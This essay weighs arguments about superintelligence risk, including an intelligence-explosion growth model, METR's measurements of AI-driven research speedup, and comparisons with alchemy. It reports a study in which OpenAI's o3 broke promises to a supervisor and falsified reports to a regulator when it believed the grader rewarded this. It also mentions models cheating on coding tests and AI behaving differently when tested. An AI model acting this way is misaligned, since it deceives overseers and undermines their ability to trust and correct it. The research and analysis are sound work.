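After teaching a language model to predict text, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. An automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might then do what its developers intended, or it might do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards only the intended behaviour, nobody can tell which it is doing by watching it.

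In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether a model is influenced more by its beliefs about what its grader prefers or by its beliefs about what its developer's leadership prefers. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. If each copy then used the style that the grader supposedly preferred, its beliefs about the grader had more influence.

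The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader. The change was much smaller in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify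 reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

This is direct evidence for the engineering claim on which the argument for danger depends. Training produced a motive that the developers did not intend, and more training strengthened it. But the result does not look much like a paperclip maximiser. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in certain kinds of situation, not as a fixed trait, and even the late version kept its promise 13% of the time when it had learned that the grader favoured breaking it. Cegłowski's expectation of mixed motives fits these models better than the idea of a machine maximising a single fixed score. The mixture was still not safe, because the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward.

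The evidence that reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning comes from a single training run of o3. The researchers also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned in training to cheat on coding tests, and these generally favoured the grader more than the unmodified models did. But most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unmeasured ways. The researchers also could not tell whether a model sought approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim. The difference would matter a great deal in a more powerful system, because a model with another aim would have no reason to please its graders once they had lost their power over it. The results do not show that o3 had such an aim or made long-term plans to gain control.

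Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers use more reinforcement learning. They also warn that it may be hard to remove, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will favour scores as well as one that shares its developers' intentions, so training does not penalise the reward-seeking. Models may also pick up unintended behaviour from stories in which AI systems misbehave.

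### Insecure webcams and proofs about software

Cegłowski doubts that people who cannot build a secure webcam could write a lasting moral code for a machine that keeps redesigning itself, especially if they get only one chance. He also cites Ethereum, a system for turning contracts into software, where attackers quickly used a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars.

This would make danger less likely only if the same incompetence also kept people from building very capable machines. Engineers often make a product work long before they make it safe. An insecure webcam, for example, still takes good pictures. MIRI agrees that nobody should try to "solve ethics" and get everything right the first time. It recommends designs that tolerate mistakes, such as systems with limited tasks that cause few side effects and accept correction.

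Software security has also improved in a way that Cegłowski did not foresee. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs show that the programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing their own internal checks. Unlike a test, a proof covers every input within its stated limits, including those nobody has tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system.

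These proofs make "we can't build anything right" less true than it was in 2016. But "does not crash" is an easy property to state, and almost everybody wants it. Hillel Wayne, who teaches a language for checking software designs, writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Tolmach and Klaus write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying what the software should do and modelling it correctly.

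People make mistakes even when they specify small programs. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark of 161 programming problems, each with a formal specification that its creators had accepted, and judged 80 of the specifications arguably wrong. They also found that two specifications of the same problem could differ because each formalised a different defensible reading of it.

Human values are much harder to specify than a short program. Cegłowski quotes Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should do what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster, and responds, "Now go write the code." A better proof system would not supply a definition of those values. A proof about the software that runs a language model, such as a proof that it never crashes, also would not show what the model had learned from its training or whether it would keep its promises.

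## Whether self-improving AI would accelerate

The fear of a fast takeoff, which would leave people no time to correct an AI's dangerous goals, depends on the claim that AI will speed up the work of improving AI. Most people in this dispute accept that AI can help with that work, but they disagree about whether each gain would make the next one come sooner.

### A simple model of growth

Economists and forecasters often describe the feedback with a single equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines at length:

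dA/dt = kAᵖ

A stands for AI capability and t for time, so dA/dt is the rate at which capability grows. The constant k sets the speed at the start, and the exponent p sets how strongly current capability affects that rate. Doubling A multiplies the rate by about 1.4 if p is 0.5, by 2 if p is 1, and by about 2.8 if p is 1.5.

If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, then A = (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, A = eᵗ for p = 1, and A = 1/(1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5.

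| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

When p is 1.5, the expression 1 − t/2 reaches zero after two years, and the formula then gives no finite answer. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. The equation would stop matching reality before the two years were up, but it might match well until capability had grown a great deal.

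AI speeds up its own development in all three columns. Even when p is 0.5, capability grows twice as fast after two years as it did at the start. Evidence that AI is accelerating AI research is therefore not enough to show that p is above 1. In Chalmers's argument, each generation of machines improves on the last by a fixed proportion, which corresponds to p = 1 if every generation takes equally long.

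Ord shows where p might come from by starting with a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δLᵠA¹⁻ᵝ

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent φ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the easy ones run out. If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, growth is slower than exponential.

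The result can change once AI systems do the research. Labour then equals C × A, where C is the computing power available and A is how much research each unit of computing power produces. Substituting this for L and holding C constant gives p = 1 + φ − β. If φ is 0.6, for example, growth explodes when β is 0.4 (p = 1.2) but not when β is 0.8 (p = 0.8). Ord points out that A here measures efficiency, not intelligence. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

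### Ceilings and delays

Every real growth process has a limit. The simplest way to model one is to subtract a term that is tiny at first but grows faster than the rest. With p = 1 and a ceiling at K, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. Growth looks exponential while A is far below K. Its proportional rate has halved by the time A reaches K/2, and growth stops at K.

Ord lists several possible ceilings. A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Energy and matter are limited. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall short of what another kind of program could do with the same chips. Training data lack much of what people know but never write down. Growth might also stall earlier because of a weakness in the AI that began the process. Writers who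 assume that an intelligence explosion ends in perfect rationality overlook most of this list. But a ceiling protects people only if it is low enough, and the equation does not determine how high it is.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but a developer has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

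The result changes if p stays at 1.5, as in the earlier example, but improvements arrive only every six months, each based on the capability at the start of the period. A is then about 8.8 after two years, when the continuous equation had no finite value. Growth is still fast, with A reaching about 72 after three years and more than 4,000 after four.

In a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, the generation time shrinks to zero. Computers double in speed after two years and then do the work of designing their successors, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of no more than four years. Ord considers this unrealistic, because every loop probably has some minimum length. Designing a successor to the best chip-making machines takes decades, and developing better training methods takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around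 a model in seconds, but changing only those tools would probably soon stop helping.

Ord thinks it more plausible that growth would speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the loop can get no shorter, and finally level off. He adds that AI could be dangerous without any of the exotic growth curves. Even if it made research ten times faster with no further acceleration, society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

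### Brain surgery, childhood and data

Three of Cegłowski's objections on Idle Words concern this feedback loop. He says he cannot become the best neurosurgeon in history by finding the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and repeatedly operating on it. Brains are too interconnected for that, and artificial minds may be too. If he is right, greater capability would contribute little to further improvement, and p would be close to zero.

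MIRI replies that software differs from brains in this respect. A person who discovered a better way to build neurons could not use it on their own brain, but a program that found a faster way to do its own arithmetic could install the change and restart, or build a new program that includes it. The reply is sound, and developers don't need anything like surgery anyway, because they use today's models to write code and run experiments for the next model, which they then train. A model can help with that without understanding which of its own parts makes it good at programming.

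Cegłowski's objection from childhood implies a long minimum time between generations of self-improving AI. He argues that intelligent creatures begin helpless and need years of contact with the world. He adds that events in the world take seconds or longer, that an AI would at first have only people to learn from, and that more intelligent animals have longer childhoods.

MIRI answers that machines can gain experience in parallel. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years makes 100,000 patient visits, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A program trained on a year of the service's data would have the equivalent of about fifty thousand years of one doctor's practice. This is a good answer for anything that many people are doing at once, but it is weaker for slow events, since a year of records cannot show how a new treatment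 affects patients ten years later.

Cegłowski's objection from "actual AI" is that progress comes from more data. In the model, this means that growth depends on an input that people supply. MIRI mostly did not dispute this. It replied that research on the dangers could be worthwhile even if smarter machines were far off, and added in brackets that Cegłowski might be wrong about current AI. Measurements from 2026, discussed below, suggest that his description of the field is out of date.

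### Chollet, Yudkowsky and Chiang

François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, made a more developed case in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is situated, meaning that it depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up one conveyor belt to raise a factory's output. He also argued that very intelligent people do not take over the world, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago could have done little with their intelligence.

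Chollet also argued that friction limits self-improvement. Many systems already improve themselves, he wrote. Better robots build better robots, empires use their armies to conquer the means to raise larger ones, and rich investors have more to invest. None of these systems has grown explosively, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks and opponents react. He gave science as the closest example, saying that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, although far more people worked on it. In an interview transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he said people can certainly accelerate problem-solving, but that changing one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

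In a reply that MIRI published in December 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience of its environment but denies that it must therefore need a lot. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had just taught itself in three days to play Go better than any person, without studying human games. Yudkowsky also rejects the inference from human geniuses. He argues that people all have nearly the same kind of brain, so the modest differences between them reveal little about a mind that has a hundred times the hardware and runs a million times faster. Similarly, the best chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that people could never reach the Moon.

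Yudkowsky answers the argument from friction by pointing to the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks because people find ways around them. This refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems achieve at best linear growth in practice. But it does not establish an intelligence explosion, since the economy's growth of a few per cent a year has also required more workers, machines and energy. Yudkowsky also attributes the slow progress of science to human bureaucracies getting in their own way, but he does not defend this claim in the reply.

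Go is also an unusually favourable case because its rules are fixed, a program can play millions of games against itself, and each game ends with a clear winner. Most research has no such clear measure of success. Harder problems could take a machine longer than days even if, as Yudkowsky thought, no sharp boundary separates Go from the problems people solve.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang added another analogy in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute. A compiler that produces fast programs can translate its own code to become faster. Translating the same code again brings no further gain, so somebody has to write a better compiler. Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement does occur, but in civilisations, which accumulate tools and knowledge over generations.

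In the model, Chiang's compiler stops improving after one round, which shows that a program can improve itself once without starting an intelligence explosion. The analogy fits language models poorly, because a compiler cannot invent a new method of compiling, while a language model can propose a change to a training program, write the code and test the result. Whether that process would accelerate depends on how good the proposals are and how quickly good ones run out.

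### Harder ideas and scarce computing power

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so steady progress needs ever more effort. As one example, he cites economists who found that doubling the density of components on a computer chip had come to require about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

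This is good evidence that β is above zero, but not that p is below 1. Chip density doubled about twenty times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If every doubling of density also doubled the number of AI researchers that a company could run, the supply of researchers would grow much faster than the need for them. The comparison leaves out the factories, which take years to build, and AI software may follow a different pattern from chips. Still, Thorstad's figure is compatible with acceleration when the research produces its own researchers.

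Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this point. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so when a player's rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither the rating nor the odds is obviously the right measure of intelligence.

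Computing power may be a more serious constraint. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a company with a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips would have a long queue to use them. The speed of research would then depend on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. If speed is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power, a hundredfold increase in labour alone makes research ten times faster. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power, the same increase in labour achieves nothing once all the chips are in use.

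In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In their basic analysis, labour could replace computing power fairly easily. But when they accounted for experiments on the best models needing more computing power as those models grow, neither input was much use without the other. Data on four companies over ten years are too limited to show which result is right.

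In his 2017 reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had ordinary computers, progress would become perhaps fifty times faster. The equal-shares formula gives about thirty-two. He thus accepted a large bottleneck and still expected a dramatic result.

The time needed to run tests also limits how fast AI could improve itself. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents whose intelligence helps them choose better hypotheses but cannot make a test run faster. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were quick, as with software. Luuk built the fixed test time into the simulation, so the results illustrate the argument but do not confirm it. AI research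 lies somewhere between the two cases, because it happens almost entirely on computers but training a large model takes far longer than running an ordinary program.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Several groups have tried to measure the feedback directly. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial between February and June 2025. It asked 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. METR (2026), a later update, reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had believed AI was making them faster, which is a reason to distrust surveys on the subject.

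METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original study now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because AI had become so useful that people avoided working without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

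AI developers report much larger effects on their own work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because AI can write longer code that does the same job.

Even a real gain in coding speed would speed up research by a smaller factor. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, work that took 100 hours would take 64, so research would be about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding became instantaneous, research would be less than 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60 hours of reading, thinking and waiting for experiments would remain.

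The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the progress of the models themselves. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined performance data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. The earlier period used for comparison began in March 2024, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

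Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, sets out the main limitations. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. Most of the tasks had clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

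In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates that they improved two to three times as fast. Better methods require both labour and experiments, and if these matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that number, or roughly four to nine times. Because the easy ideas also run out faster, her final estimate is about ten times.

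Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR warned that the staff figures were unreliable, according to 凤凰网's *AI加速自身发展，研究称Anthropic模型改进速度近乎翻倍* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one by Reuters. Cotra's own estimate depends on assumptions about how labour and computing power combine, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

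METR's finding is strong evidence against the view that AI cannot help to improve AI. It is much weaker evidence about p, because the model produces a doubling of pace both with p = 0.5, after two years, and with p = 1.5, much sooner. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on returns at levels of capability that nobody has reached. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. As Mowshowitz notes, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, so nobody can dismiss the possibility. But a single change of speed at one company does not show that the acceleration will compound, and it falls far short of MIRI's 2017 proposition that doubling times would be closer to weeks than to years.

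### Sixty years without an explosion

In late 2025 Mohamed El Louadi, a professor of management in Tunis, argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the historical record had already refuted the idea of an intelligence explosion, with "exactly zero instances" in the sixty years since Good's paper. He wrote that no system had improved itself continuously without people, and that people had conceived every major advance in design from 2023 to 2025. Performance had improved smoothly as computing power increased, with no sudden acceleration. Annual spending on research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a standard test, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6.

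The MMLU figures are weak evidence because the benchmark is scored as a percentage, so gains must shrink as models approach 100, however quickly the models are improving in other ways. The sixty years since Good's prediction are also weaker evidence than they seem. Good predicted an explosion once a machine surpassed people at designing machines, and for nearly all of that time no machine came close. Similarly, the fact that nobody had seen a nuclear chain reaction by 1940 was weak evidence against the possibility, because nobody had yet assembled enough uranium.

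El Louadi's claim that there was no sign of acceleration is also out of date. METR dates the change of pace at Anthropic to October 2025, the month before he finished the paper. Factors other than AI probably played a larger role then, so he could hardly have detected the feedback in public data. His claim about autonomy has held up better. Anthropic says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that this outcome is not inevitable. METR likewise found, according to 凤凰网, that AI could not yet make fully autonomous contributions to the most critical stages of training. By December 2026, AI was contributing to an acceleration, but people were still involved and no explosion had been recorded.

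### Whether society sets the pace

Even if AI improves rapidly, it might change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a separate species. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated this position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find ways to make them faster.

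They also doubt that current measurements show how close AI is to automating research. Most use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. The result seriously challenges any extrapolation from METR's benchmarks, because choosing a worthwhile question is a large part of research.

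Cotra's analysis suggests a reply to their claim about pace. AI companies matter most for self-improvement, and Anthropic's staff have already reorganised their work around AI. Unlike a drug company, Anthropic does not need a regulator's permission to run an experiment, and its next model can improve even if the rest of the economy does not adopt the current ones. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would therefore delay the benefits of AI but not an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory.

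Kapoor and colleagues could answer that a powerful model in a laboratory can still change the outside world only through slow institutions. That is true of a system that follows the rules, but a misaligned system would have no reason to wait for approval. The obstacles that slow a new medicine would restrain it only where somebody could enforce them, for example by controlling its access to money, laboratories and computers.

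## Comparisons with alchemy and other episodes in the history of science

Both sides of the dispute argue from the history of science. Critics compare AI with alchemy, string theory or the failed attempt to base mathematics on logic, while defenders point to the Wright brothers and the physicists who foresaw the atomic bomb. Such comparisons can be vivid without supporting any conclusion, so we need a way to test them.

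### What an argument from analogy needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form of an argument by analogy. A source case resembles a target case in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used this form to argue that other planets might have life, since they orbit the sun and rotate as the Earth does, and several have moons. The similarities are real, but Reid had no reason to think that moons or rotation produce life.

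Joseph Priestley had a better argument in 1769. He knew that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical force inside it. Gravity also vanishes inside a hollow sphere of uniform density, because it weakens with the square of the distance. Priestley suggested that electrical force obeys the same law, and he was right. His argument was better because the law he carried over from gravity produces the effect that the two cases share.

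*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a shared system of relations, which can hold between things that look nothing alike. The philosopher John Norton argues that no formal template separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each depends on a fact about the particular cases (discussed in Bartha, 2020, *Norton's material theory of analogy*). A sound argument from analogy therefore has to identify a relation that produces the conclusion in the source case, show that it also holds in the target case, and check for differences that would break the argument. Even then, the conclusion is only plausible. Darwin thought the analogy with breeding domestic animals made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree".

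### Alchemy and the study of mind

Cegłowski begins his comparison on Idle Words by defending the alchemists, who did careful experiments, kept notebooks and correctly believed that matter consists of tiny particles that can recombine. But some products of a reaction are gases or liquids that evaporate, and the alchemists' instruments were too imprecise to reveal mass balance, the rule that the products weigh as much as the ingredients. They were also misled by mercury, which they put at the centre of their system because it is the only metal that is liquid at room temperature, although it is not very interesting chemically. Mercury also damages the nervous system, and Cegłowski jokes that thought experiments about superintelligence have a similar effect.

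He then imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Isaac Newton or the alchemist George Starkey. They would look up the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn base metals into gold, and learn that people can now do this. They would also learn things no alchemist could have foreseen: the gold is radioactive, nobody is very excited about it, and the same knowledge yields a new metal, two handfuls of which can blow up a city.

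Cegłowski thinks the study of mind is in the same state as alchemy was. Consciousness, sleep, dreams and childhood play may be vital clues, or some of them may mislead researchers as mercury misled alchemists. An alchemist might have classed both rock and wood as "substance" without suspecting how much more complex wood was. People may be underestimating the complexity of the mind in the same way.

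Cegłowski's comparison with alchemy is meant to show that people who lack the central discovery in their field cannot tell which clues matter, so they make poor forecasts about its greatest prize. This is reasonable, but it counts against all confident forecasts. An alchemist who declared transmutation impossible or harmless would have been as wrong as one who expected to get rich from it. In Cegłowski's own account, the philosopher's stone turned out to be both possible and extremely dangerous.

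MIRI replies that the mystery of consciousness seems separate from the mystery of problem-solving. It allows that consciousness might be what happens when a mind uses its problem-solving procedure on itself. But it thinks engineers who don't understand consciousness might still build a machine that pursues goals flexibly, and that they might do so without making the machine conscious. Since 2017, developers have built systems that prove theorems and write software without any agreed theory of consciousness, which supports the claim about understanding. However, the reply covers only one of Cegłowski's clues. People also lack a theory of problem-solving that would predict in detail what a language model will learn from its training.

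Engineers may not need that theory either. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working devices have almost always come before the science that explains them. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the aeroplane preceded the aerodynamics of flight. He says this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study a complicated one only after it becomes useful.

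His examples suggest that the alchemy comparison is weakened by the fact that AI developers have machines that work, whereas the alchemists never made gold. But a machine can work long before anyone knows how to make it safe. Many steam boilers burst during the decades when they drove factories and engineers had only a poor idea of when one would fail.

### Alchemy as a charge against AI research

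In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the comparison with alchemy to argue that AI research had reached a dead end. He saw early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues.

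Dreyfus thought AI researchers had wrongly assumed that intelligence is a continuum, so that success at easy tasks was progress towards hard ones. He argued that everyday activities such as using language require three human abilities that digital computers could not have: drawing on what lies at the fringe of consciousness, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who he said had distilled mercury from what seemed to be dirt and then spent centuries refusing to believe that they could not turn lead into gold by chemistry. People did eventually make gold from lead, but only by changing atomic nuclei.

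Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, answered that this history was too thin to support a comparison with alchemy. Dreyfus had relied mostly on a 1963 anthology describing the earliest programs. Papert arranged for him to play chess against a newer program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where both men worked, and the program won easily. Papert also argued that Dreyfus mistook maturity for stagnation, because researchers in a maturing field turn from whole demonstrations to specialised problems.

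Papert's most useful point is his distinction between tasks that are impossible for any finite machine and tasks that are merely beyond current theory, too expensive, or short of talented people to work on them. The comparison of AI with alchemy requires an absolute barrier, but small programs on small computers could equally have failed for any of the other three reasons. Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

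Later events favoured Papert. Digital computers now play chess better than any person, and they also translate and converse, although Dreyfus had classed the use of natural language as beyond them. His analogy has lasted better in one respect, because developers built language models by training neural networks on data rather than by refining the hand-written rules he criticised. Somewhat similarly, physicists made gold only after they stopped relying on chemistry. But training neural networks did not require the new kind of computer he expected.

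The comparison with alchemy came up again in 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy because it increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody understood, according to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018). He and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they did not mean the word as an insult, since alchemy produced practical results.

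LeCun found Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He warned that the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because no theorem guaranteed that training would converge on a solution. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that the problem was more about teaching than theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn what experts had picked up through practice. The two men disagreed less than they seemed to, since both accepted that the methods worked and that people understood them poorly.

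Windows on Theory also likens early cryptography to alchemy, before Claude Shannon and later Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman transformed the subject. Cryptography is a more worrying precedent than the steam engine because people try to break ciphers. A cipher can work perfectly until a cleverer person breaks it, and its users may not find out.

By 2025, people who feared superintelligence were making the comparison themselves. According to Albergotti's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes AI companies as building software they do not understand, by a process closer to alchemy than to science. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports the book's conclusion that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the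 same comparison with pride. VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* quotes him describing an alchemy that extracts the secrets of data and produces a result so mysterious that "you can study it for years".

In *Science in the Age of Algorithmic Chrysopoeia?* (chrysopoeia means making gold), Aliman and Kester argue that nobody can build a superintelligence. They note that physicists can make gold from bismuth, but only at prohibitive cost. Their argument depends on the claim that a civilisation's greatest creative leaps do not come from any algorithm, and the history of gold-making provides no evidence for this.

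### Why one comparison supports opposite conclusions

Nearly everyone who makes the comparison agrees that people are better at building AI systems than at explaining them, but any conclusion about how capable or dangerous the systems will become needs a further premise.

| Feature of alchemy | Further premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Its methods could never reach its goal | Current AI methods have a similar limit | AI will stall |
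| Alchemists could not tell good clues from bad | People who study minds cannot either | Forecasts about superintelligence are unreliable |
| Recipes worked for unknown reasons | Simple experiments would reveal the reasons | Researchers should do more basic work |
| Alchemists handled substances whose dangers they did not understand | A superintelligence must be safe at the first attempt | Building one by trial and error will probably end in disaster |

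The premise about a limit has held up poorly since 1965. The premise about forecasts is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because anyone who thinks AI is alchemy has little basis for confidently predicting how it will end. They could reply that ignorance makes failure likely whenever success is a narrow target, just as mixing chemicals at random rarely produces a medicine. But developers test AI systems and keep what works rather than choosing at random, so the disagreement is about whether a system that passes those tests would stay safe once it was much more capable.

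### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The calculation that opened Cegłowski's talk is a case where theory did settle a question about catastrophe. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts. The physicists had to find out whether this reaction could sustain itself, which would require burning air to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy to its surroundings.

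Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report dated 1946. They compared the energy gained from fusion with the energy that hot electrons lose as radiation. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a very high rate. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, so the reaction would die out.

The physicists could trust this answer because they knew how much energy each reaction released, understood radiation, and had assumed a value for the main unknown that overstated the danger. Cegłowski's description of the physics as "fairly well understood" makes the result sound a little more secure than it was. The report conceded that its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation, and called for further work.

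Nothing comparable exists for AI. Ord's growth equation is the nearest equivalent, since it also has a threshold, with growth exploding only if the exponent p is above 1. But nobody can measure p at levels of capability that no machine has reached. Researchers also can't rule out an explosion by assuming the worst, as the physicists did, because the worst plausible values of p do produce one. The equation also leaves out the machine's goals. And unlike nitrogen, a capable AI might behave differently when it is being tested.

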